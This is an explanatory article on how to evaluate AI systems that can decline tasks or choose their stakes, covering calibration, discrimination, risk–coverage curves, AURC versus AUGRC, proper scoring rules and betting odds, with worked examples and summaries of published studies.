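# Evaluating AI systems that choose when to act and how much to stake

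## What must an evaluation separate when a system can decline a task or choose its stake?

Most tests of AI systems set a fixed list of tasks and count the successes. That is enough if the system must attempt every task and all tasks weigh the same. But many systems can now decline a task or choose their stake. A language model may reply that it does not know, a software agent may turn down a job, and a trading agent decides how much money to put behind each forecast. Results then depend on how able the system is, how well it judges its own chances, and how it uses that judgement. Evaluators borrow tools from older fields, including selective prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers that can reject an input; the scoring of probability forecasts, which has its roots in meteorology; and the mathematics of betting, where John Kelly's 1956 paper is still the starting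 point.

### Three systems that choose

Abstention here means a system's choice not to answer, act or bet on an item. The simplest case is a quiz that lets the system skip questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gave 36 language models 6,000 hard factual questions and instructed them to answer only when confident. Its index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one and gives zero for each abstention.

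An agent that may refuse a job has to estimate its chances before doing any of the work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if its code worked and lost a dollar if it failed; declining was free. The researchers chose contracts that each model had an even chance of completing. Accepting everything or declining everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that always predicted its own success correctly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

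A bettor also chooses how much to stake. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI assistants for win, draw and loss probabilities and a virtual bet of up to 100 dollars about a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches. The budget reset for each match, so a loss did not reduce the amount available for the next bet. Real bettors draw every stake from one bankroll, and KellyBench, a benchmark built around that constraint, requires models to do the same.

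### Four properties that one score mixes

Two imaginary agents, A and B, give the same answers to ten questions. Each also reports a probability of success for every answer, called its stated confidence.

| Item | Answer | A's confidence | B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| 3 | right | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 5 | right | 0.80 | 0.96 |
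| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 8 | right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is 60% for both agents. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the absolute confidence level. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Uninformative confidence scores 0.5. The answers in the table form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has higher confidence in 20 of them. Both agents rank the items in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83.

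Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of success at that confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a well-calibrated system that is right on three quarters of the answers it marks 75%. Agents A and B both have a success rate of 0.60, but A's mean confidence is 0.70 and B's is 0.93, so A overrates itself by 10 percentage points and B by 33. Comparing means is a rough check, because overconfidence on some items can offset underconfidence on others. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the bands, but ten answers are too few for this.

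The decision policy is the rule by which a system turns its confidence into acting, abstaining and staking. If the system can only act or abstain, the rule is just a threshold *t*, the probability of success above which acting has a higher expected return than abstaining. In the contracts that Barkan and his co-workers offered, a success earned a dollar and a failure lost one, so *t* was 0.5. If a failure loses three times what a success earns, *t* rises to 0.75. Suppose that A and B, which have the same answers and the same ranking, each apply this higher threshold to their own confidence. A attempts the first five items, makes one error and finishes one point up, while B attempts all ten, makes four errors and finishes six points down. Risk–coverage curves, proper scoring rules and Kelly growth each treat this pair differently, and the table is the test case for all three.

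B's fault is fairly cheap to repair. Anyone with a long enough record of its past answers could relabel 0.94 as 0.70, 0.80 as 0.30 and so on, and B would turn into A. No relabelling that keeps the order can improve discrimination. For that, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) observes, developers typically have to change the model's architecture or training. (The vocabulary varies by field: psychologists speak of metacognitive sensitivity, forecasters of discrimination or resolution.)

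A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong answers, and this problem is easier to overlook. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right on 90% of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is near zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Another imaginary model is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, which looks much worse, but its confidence identifies every error. In a milder, real example, *Chinese Decision* (2026), a report on a family of decision-making models in three sizes, found that the largest had the higher calibration error, but its confidence was still the best at separating correct decisions from mistakes. Setting aside the least confident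 fifth of its decisions raised its accuracy to 94.7%, compared with 92.5% and 93.2% for the smaller models. Its advantage in separating correct decisions from mistakes remained after correcting for its greater accuracy.

A system's policy for when to answer can fail independently of its confidence estimates. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose a stated number of points, from 0.1 to 100. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only if its confidence is above λ/(1+λ), so at a penalty of 100 it should decline to answer below 99% confidence. The models still answered nearly everything. When the researchers applied this threshold to the models' stated confidence on a very hard exam, losses at high penalties shrank for all ten models, so the policy was partly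 at fault. All ten still scored below zero, the score of a system that never answers, so their confidence was also at fault.

Barkan and his co-workers, by contrast, found that models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated confidence, but that this confidence was too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more over successive contracts because it became more cautious and accepted fewer jobs, although its discrimination did not improve. An evaluator who saw only the profit figures could easily have mistaken the increase for growing self-knowledge.

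### Accuracy on attempted items

When a system can abstain, "accuracy" becomes ambiguous. Coverage is the share of items on which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. Accuracy on attempted items is one minus selective risk, and a system can raise it by attempting only easy items. For example, on an exam with 100 questions, 30 of them easy, one system answers only the easy questions and gets 27 right. A second system answers all 100 and gets 75 right, including 29 of the easy ones. The first system has the higher accuracy on attempted items, 90% to 75%, even though the second gets more of both the easy and the hard questions right.

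A result is easier to interpret when coverage and selective risk both improve. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide which of a model's trivia answers to release. Compared with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence, it raised coverage (the share of questions answered) from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk (the error rate among those answers) from 23.0% to 14.5%. If coverage had fallen instead, the error rate alone would not have shown whether the component selected answers better than the filter or just released fewer.

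An error rate can be calculated over the questions a model failed to answer correctly or over the answers it gave. The two rates are useful to different users and can rank models differently. Jackson and his colleagues report a "hallucination rate", the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. The rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 64% for Grok 4, and they count Haiku among the more reliable models. But Haiku was right on only 16% of all questions, and Grok 4 on 39%. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and Grok 4 to about 39%. Haiku was much more likely to abstain when it did not know the answer, but the answers it did give were more likely to be wrong than Grok 4's.

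Combining everything into one index is not enough either. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero on the original test, which would have placed it fourth out of 36. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the benchmark, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and found that its accuracy over all questions was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the index did not change. On the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score.

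A model may decline because it is uncertain or because a safety policy forbids the answer. Ravikumar (2026) argues in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that evaluations should score the two separately. Otherwise, a cautious content policy would make the model seem better or worse at recognizing what it doesn't know.

### Odds, price and implied probability

Profit raises the same difficulties, but explaining them requires some betting arithmetic. On a prediction market, a trader buys a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 40 cents, the buyer gains 60 cents or loses 40. The purchase breaks even on average if the event has a 40% chance, so traders read the price as a probability, called the implied probability.

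If a contract's price is *q* and its true chance of paying out is *p*, the expected profit on one contract is *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*, which is called the edge. A dollar buys 1/*q* contracts, so the expected profit per dollar staked is *p*/*q* − 1. An edge of five points therefore yields an expected profit of 50% of the stake at a price of 10 cents, but only about 6% at 80 cents. A real bettor does not know *p* and has to use its own estimate.

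Bookmakers quote decimal odds, the total that a winning one-dollar bet pays back, including the stake. Odds of 3 return three dollars, two of them profit. Fair odds on an outcome with probability *p* are 1/*p* (Whelan, 2026, *Basics of Betting Markets*), so odds of 3 would imply a probability of one third if they were fair. Bookmakers keep a margin by offering less than fair odds. Suppose a football match has odds of 1.80 for a home win, 3.60 for a draw and 4.50 for an away win. The reciprocals are 0.556, 0.278 and 0.222, and their sum, 1.056, is called the overround. Dividing each reciprocal by the overround gives implied probabilities of 52.6%, 26.3% and 21.1%. A bettor who believed these probabilities would expect to lose about five cents on every dollar staked. They match the bookmaker's own probabilities only if the margin is the same on every outcome, a condition Whelan states in *Calculating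 the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*.

A quiz that penalises errors has the same structure as a bet, except that a bettor can also choose how much to stake. Terven and his colleagues award 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and nothing for abstention. These scores equal the profit from buying, at price *t*, one contract that pays 1 if it wins, or from not buying it. A bettor should therefore buy when their estimated probability of winning exceeds the price, just as a model should answer when its confidence exceeds *t*.

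### What profit mixes

Profit measures what a system gained, which depends on the quality of its forecasts, the sizes of its stakes and luck. In the World Cup experiment, the four assistants named the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Claude and Grok had almost identical Brier scores, which measure the squared error of the stated probabilities (0.4705 and 0.4706; lower is better). Yet Claude lost 18.1% of the money it staked, while Grok gained 10.3%. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the bookmaker's favourite and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok bet against the favourite five times in 104 matches and staked more when it was more confident.

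Grok's 10.3% does not prove skill at betting. Betting a flat 100 dollars on the favourite in every match would have required no forecasting and made 1,041 dollars, which is about 10% of the money staked and more in dollars than any of the assistants made. Ding and his colleagues note that favourites won more often than their prices implied in this tournament. Backing favourites therefore suited this tournament, but would have done badly in one with many upsets.

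Replaying the same forecasts under different staking rules isolates the effect of the stakes. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took archived forecasts and prices from a trading agent on the prediction market Polymarket and changed only the betting rule. Staking ten dollars on each of 58 trades returned −10.7% on the money staked. Spreading the same 580 dollars over those trades in proportion to the estimated edge returned −55.5%, because the forecaster was often most wrong where it saw the largest edge. The researchers' own system, which discarded doubtful trades and sized the rest by a cautious version of Kelly's formula, returned +15.9%. That result is weaker evidence because it rests on 42 trades from the system's own archive, some of them still unresolved and valued at market prices. The comparison between the two losing rules is stronger because both used the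 same forecasts, trades and total outlay.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) leaves money out and scores only the probabilities. That works for a forecaster, but it ignores the staking decisions that a buyer of a trading agent also cares about. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting forecast scores and returns side by side, together with trading costs and the return of a passive strategy. Luck can still affect these results. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), some agents beat a fund that tracks the American stock market, but none earned a statistically significant return beyond what its market exposure would explain, and a single year-long run was not enough to distinguish most of the models.

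## What does a risk–coverage curve show, and what does it miss?

Risk–coverage analysis deals only with the choice between acting and abstaining, not with how much to stake. Its central rule comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied character-recognition machines that could reject a character instead of guessing. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection, where *d* is less than 1. If the machine has probability *p* of classifying an item correctly, its average penalty is 1 − *p* for classifying the item and *d* for rejecting it. The machine should therefore classify the item when *p* is above 1 − *d*, which is the same as the threshold *t*.

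Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. Raising the threshold slightly rejects only items whose chance of error is 1 − *t*, so an evaluator can work out how many errors this avoids without checking any answers. But the calculation is correct only if the probabilities are. Agent B's inflated confidences imply an error rate of 7%, when the actual rate is 40%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object.

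Much of the current vocabulary comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. In a selective classifier, one part gives an answer and another decides whether to release it. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can guarantee when at least one of the rules it can choose from labels every case correctly. Such a learner can avoid errors by answering only when every rule that fits its training data gives the same answer. If the set of rules is finite, the share of cases it has to decline shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With linear classifiers there is no such guarantee, and some distributions of cases force the learner to decline everything. They note that this optimal selection rule is not a threshold on a confidence score, although most people use such thresholds. A risk–coverage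 curve drawn from confidence scores therefore describes only one way of selecting answers, and a better one may exist.

### Building the curve

To draw the curve, an evaluator needs an answer and a confidence for every item, including items the system would otherwise decline. The evaluator sorts the items by confidence from highest to lowest, accepts the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plots the error rate among the accepted items against their share of the total. The table shows the results for agents A and B. Its last column divides the number of errors by all ten items instead of by the number accepted.

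| Items accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk | Errors ÷ all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 70% | 2 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

At full coverage, the selective risk is the ordinary error rate. The rest of the curve depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) reports an image classifier whose error rate fell from about 29% at full coverage to about 6% when it kept only the more confident half of its predictions.

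The curve uses confidence only to order the items, so A and B have the same curve, even though B is overconfident and accepts all ten items at a threshold where A accepts only five. Geifman and his co-authors wanted a measure with this property. They treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks, and they focus on ranking because effective ways to fix calibration already exist.

Calibration matters again when an evaluator pools confidences from different sources. If A's and B's twenty answers go into one list, the AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.75, because some of B's errors now rank above A's right answers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns of the same effect. The study rescaled confidence separately in each of five test folds, so the curve for the pooled folds can differ appreciably from the average of the five curves. An agent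 that handles several kinds of task may well have the same problem, with one confidence scale for code and another for search.

Language models' stated confidence often takes only a few distinct values, so answers tie and the order within each tied group is arbitrary. Two evaluators could therefore get different curves from the same answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) avoids this by averaging over all orders of the tied items.

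### One number for the whole curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, which is 0.189 for A and B. Lower is better. A random ranking would average 0.40, the error rate. A perfect ranking would put the six right answers first and give selective risks of zero six times, then 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, for an average of 0.113. Geifman and his co-authors subtract this best possible value to get the excess AURC, here 0.076, which makes problems of different difficulty easier to compare. Later work found that the subtraction doesn't entirely remove the influence of accuracy.

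*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the selective risk a user should expect if their target coverage were drawn uniformly at random. Few users choose their coverage that way, but the interpretation makes clear that AURC gives every coverage level equal weight.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) worked out how much each error contributes to AURC in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. The system accepts an item at every coverage above 1 − *G*, where *G* is the share of items with lower confidence. At coverage *c*, each accepted item counts in proportion to 1/*c*, because the average covers fewer items when coverage is low. Integrating 1/*c* from 1 − *G* to 1 gives the item a weight of −ln(1 − *G*). These weights average one, so AURC is the error rate weighted towards confident errors.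 An error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts 6.6 times as much as one at the median. In a sample of ten, the weights run from 2.93 for the most confident item to 0.10 for the least, and the error on item 4 alone makes up 58% of A's AURC.

The usual estimate of AURC from a finite test is biased, but it converges on the true value. In the same analysis, Zhou and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at a rate of √(ln *n*/*n*) for *n* test items, a little slower than the 1/√*n* of an ordinary average. Going from 100 to 400 items divides √(ln *n*/*n*) by 1.75 and 1/√*n* by 2. The most confident items count most towards the AURC, and their weights are also the hardest to estimate.

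### The case for AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this emphasis on confident errors. Selective risk is the right figure to give a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. But they argue that averaging it over all thresholds makes little sense, because at each threshold it ignores the items the system rejected.

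They set five requirements for a measure that covers every threshold. It should (1) respond to both accuracy and ranking, (2) improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same, (3) treat ranking in a way that has a plain interpretation, as AUROC does, (4) work with any kind of confidence score, and (5) work with measures of error other than right or wrong. By their assessment, AURC fails the second and third requirements. AUROC fails the first because it ignores accuracy, and the Brier score fails the second because it also depends on calibration.

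AURC can violate the second requirement, as the example below shows. Agents C and D also get six of ten answers right, but they rank their answers differently. Each list runs from most to least confident, with R for a right answer and W for a wrong one.

| Agent | Order of answers | Pairs ranked correctly (of 24) | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | R R R W R R W R W W | 20 | 0.189 | 0.14 |
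| C | R R R W R R R W W W | 21 | 0.174 | 0.13 |
| D | R R R R R W W W W R | 20 | 0.167 | 0.14 |

C has the same accuracy as D and ranks more pairs correctly, yet its AURC is worse, because its first error comes earlier.

The replacement that Traub and his colleagues propose is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). It averages the last column of the earlier table, the undetected failures as a share of all items, and comes to 0.14 for A and B. For large samples they derive a formula from accuracy *a* and AUROC:

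AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

This equals the chance that, of two randomly drawn items, the first is an error and has higher confidence than the second. For A and B the formula gives 0.12, which differs from 0.14 only because ten items make a coarse, stepped curve. The formula also shows that AUGRC and AUROC always rank equally accurate systems in the same order.

Traub's team compared 13 confidence functions on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six, and the rankings were stable when the team resampled the test data 500 times. This comparison shows that the two measures disagree, but which one is right depends more on the user. Someone who plans to accept only half of the answers should prefer D to C, because at that coverage D makes no errors and C gets one answer in five wrong. AURC gives D credit for this. Three members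 of Traub's team had recommended AURC two years earlier in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022).

A practical argument for AUGRC seems harder to rebut. On one dataset, AURC rated a method with lower accuracy and a poorer ranking above another method, because a handful of the other method's 446 failures were very confident. Many of the images in such failures were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC thus gives the most weight to the items whose labels are most doubtful. The same could easily happen on language-model benchmarks with faulty answer keys, though the experiments covered only images.

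### The curve and the chosen point

A system in use operates at one point on its curve, and the area under the curve cannot show whether the system chose that point well. Two systems with similar areas can suit different users. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a signal that had the lowest selective risk at 50–60% coverage when models answered from supplied text, but its curve crossed those of simpler signals near full coverage. The range of coverage used to compute the area can matter too. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, computed the area both over the whole curve and only up to 73.7% coverage, because the original work had not documented its method. The original claim that one signal beats all low-compute alternatives failed both ways, although the shorter range narrowed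 the gap.

It helps to report the risk at a few fixed coverage levels alongside the area under the curve, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does at 80% and 90%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes a threshold to reach a target risk, applies it to test questions and measures how far the actual risk lands from the target. Its target calibration error averages this gap over a range of targets. Unlike AURC and AUGRC, this metric can detect a badly placed threshold.

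### Comparing systems at matched coverage

Some models learn during training when to say that they do not know. The evaluator then has no answers to the declined questions, so can plot only a single point instead of a curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, note that two such points are hard to compare. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right may abstain no better than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, because the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%.

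One remedy is to compare systems at matched coverage. If a trained model answers 70% of questions, the evaluator sets the threshold of an external confidence filter on an untrained model so that it also answers 70%, then compares the error rates. Suppose the untrained model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong. A filter that withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 23%. A trained model that withholds equally well and also turns a net seven wrong answers into right ones leaves nine errors, a risk of 13%, so its advantage comes entirely from better answers.

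Zhang and colleagues express this as an exact identity, in which *r*₀ is the error rate before any abstention:

risk at coverage *c* = *r*₀/*c* − (answering gain) − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × (share of withheld answers that were wrong)

The answering gain is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered. The identity was applied to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL-trained model declined wrong. For a filter using the model's raw token probabilities, the figure was 59.5%. But for a filter based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, it was 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage was its answering gain, which averaged five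 percentage points. So, at least compared with a strong filter, TruthRL had mostly taught the models to answer better, although it was designed to teach abstention.

The researchers then trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter afterwards. At matched coverage, this had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, winning 17 of 27 comparisons. That is a modest lead, but the filter's threshold stays adjustable, whereas TruthRL's coverage hardly moved even when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. (*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses matched coverage to compare models' own refusals with a confidence signal.)

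### Few answers at low coverage

The left end of the curve, where the system answers the fewest questions, often shows the lowest risk but rests on the least data. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four language models answers only when all four agree. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the panel agreed on 85% and was right on 99.5% of those. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, it agreed on a third of the problems and got all ten right. With only ten answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

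Choosing the threshold on the same data weakens the evidence further. *SIFT* (2026) uses exact binomial bounds and divides the permitted chance of a wrong bound among all the candidate thresholds. With ten candidates, the upper bound on the error rate after the same ten right answers rises from 26% to 41%.

Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage, as Terven and colleagues point out. When they combine several tests, they divide the total errors by the total answers instead of averaging the tests' error rates. If a system makes one error in two answers on one test and five in 100 on another, the average of the two rates is 27.5%, but only 5.9% of its answers are wrong.

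### Agents that pass on what they decline

A risk–coverage curve leaves out what happens to the items an agent declines, which something else usually has to handle. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, built an agent in which a fast decision model, Jev, chooses among fixed options and hands over to a large language model when its confidence is low. The AURC of Jev's decisions was 0.019, against 0.145 for handing over at random, although its calibration was only moderate (ECE 0.129). The agent's success over 100 tasks fell from 95% to 88% as the confidence threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.95, even though the curve implies that a higher threshold should make the agent safer. The large model working alone also succeeded on 88%, so raising the threshold mainly passed decisions to a fallback that was no better.

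Changing the threshold also changes what the agent does next, and therefore which decisions it faces later, so an evaluator cannot work out the agent's behaviour at one threshold by sorting decisions recorded at another. *GroundControl* (2026), which studies navigation agents, avoids this problem by ranking whole episodes after they end. That gives a valid risk–coverage curve, but the curve measures how well uncertainty identifies failed episodes. An agent that stopped partway through an episode might do better or worse than the curve suggests.

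A risk–coverage curve also misses actions that an agent never proposes. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) used a small open model to score the tool calls of larger agents. Accepting the half with the highest scores raised accuracy by 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The method failed on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where most errors were calls that the agent should have made but didn't. Scoring only the proposed calls can't detect these omissions.

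### When the tasks change

A risk–coverage curve describes a system on a particular mix of tasks. Suppose that at a fixed threshold a system accepts 90% of easy tasks and gets 2% of those wrong, and accepts 30% of hard tasks and gets 20% of those wrong. If 80% of the test tasks are easy, coverage is 78% and selective risk is 3.4%. If only 20% of tasks are easy in deployment, coverage falls to 42% and selective risk rises to 12.3%, even though the system and threshold are the same.

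Formal guarantees have the same limit. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a standard method that picks a threshold so that selective risk stays below a target with high probability. The guarantee applies to independent cases from the same distribution as the calibration data. It also sets no minimum coverage, so a system could meet its target while declining nearly every case.

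Changing the mix of cases can have a large effect. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eight small language models on records of real patients with rare diseases. The models' first diagnosis was right in about 40% of cases of the less rare diseases, but in at most 4.6% of cases of the rarest. If a system is right on a share *p* of cases and answers a share *c*, its selective accuracy cannot exceed *p*/*c*. At 10% coverage, these models could therefore reach at most 46% on the rarest diseases, and better calibration or ranking could not have raised them to a target of 50%. Larger models were right on 16–22% of the same cases and did not face this limit.

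Jaeger and colleagues found in 2022 that researchers had evaluated confidence functions almost exclusively on data resembling the training set. When Jaeger's team added corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and entirely new classes, the simplest baseline, the classifier's own highest output probability, did best overall. An operator can't always tell which confidence signal is better from the scores a deployed system returns. Jiang and colleagues prove that the better of two signals in one situation can be the worse in another, even when the scores and accuracy are identical. Choosing between them then requires more information, such as a sample of deployment cases with known answers.

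## What do proper scoring rules reward, and how should they treat abstention?

Agents A and B have the same risk–coverage curve, but a scoring rule can give them different scores because it uses their stated probabilities. The evaluator scores each item from its stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then averages over the test. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better.

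On the ten answers in the first table, A has a Brier score of 0.162 and B has 0.317. An agent that always reported the base rate (the overall success rate, 0.60) would score 0.240. A's confidence is therefore more informative than the base rate, while a user would do better to ignore B's confidence and assume that each of its answers has a 60% chance of being right. The log scores give the same ranking: −0.49 for A, −0.67 for the constant report and −0.98 for B.

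### Why an honest report scores best

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that something has probability *p* expects the best score from reporting *p*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and trace the idea back at least to 1952. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the true chance is *p* and the report is *c*, then

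expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

= (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when *c* = *p*. For the log score, the expected value is *p* ln *c* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *c*), which also peaks at *c* = *p*.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. The absolute difference between probability and outcome has an expected value of *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, which is linear in *c*, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless *p* is one half. At *p* = 0.6, a forecaster who reports 0.6 expects an error of 0.48, while one who reports 1 expects 0.40. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a starker case, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. Giving each colour a probability of zero produces a total absolute error of 1 whichever ball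 is drawn, while giving each colour one third produces an error of 4/3.

Under a proper scoring rule, a system expects to score best by reporting what it believes, but that belief may be wrong. B might sincerely believe that its chances average 93%. It would then score just as badly as if it had exaggerated on purpose, so the score can't show which happened.

### What a confident error costs

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident errors. On item 4, which both agents got wrong, A reported 0.82 and B reported 0.97. Their Brier penalties are 0.67 and 0.94, and their log scores are −1.71 and −3.51. If B had reported 0.999, its Brier penalty would have risen only to 0.998, but its log score would have fallen to −6.91. If B had reported 1, its log score would have been minus infinity, and so would its average, however many later items it got right.

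*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four institutions' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193, where lower is better), but its log score was infinitely bad because it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable for a score to treat calling a very rare event impossible as an unforgivable mistake.

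The log score also penalizes smaller overstatements more heavily when they are near the ends of the scale. A forecaster who reports 0.69 when the chance is 0.60, or 0.99 when it is 0.90, is nine percentage points too high and adds 0.0081 to its expected Brier score in either case. Under the log score, the second overstatement adds about eight times as much to the expected penalty as the first. Whether that is excessive depends on what the probabilities are for. False certainty can ruin a system that stakes money in proportion to its confidence, and the log score measures the growth of a bettor's bankroll (a later section derives this). Selten's objection is stronger for a system that only decides whether to answer.

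### Murphy's three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that show where a forecaster gains and loses. Group the *N* items by stated probability. Group *k* has *n*ₖ items, a stated probability *c*ₖ and a success rate *o*ₖ, and the overall success rate is *o*. Then

Brier score = *o*(1 − *o*) + (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*c*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)²

Murphy called the three terms uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. Reliability is the squared gap between stated probability and success rate, so despite its name, a higher value means more error. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall rate, and higher resolution lowers the score.

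The formula is exact if all items in a group have the same stated probability, so suppose A and B each reported only two values, the average of their five highest confidences and the average of their five lowest. Four of the five high-confidence answers are right, and two of the five low-confidence answers are right.

| Agent | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
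| A, two values | 0.240 | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.211 |
| B, two values | 0.240 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.332 |
| Always 0.60 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |

The whole difference between A and B is in the reliability term, which relabelling could repair.

Grouping throws information away, and A's score is worse here than its real 0.162. Dimitriadis and his co-authors avoid choosing groups. They fit the non-decreasing relation between confidence and success that best matches the data, and measure how much the score would improve if the forecaster had used it. Applied to all ten confidences, this method gives A a miscalibration of 0.045 and B one of 0.200. Both have a discrimination of 0.123, and the parts add up exactly to 0.162 and 0.317. (With ten items the fit flatters the discrimination term, since it follows some of the luck in the data.)

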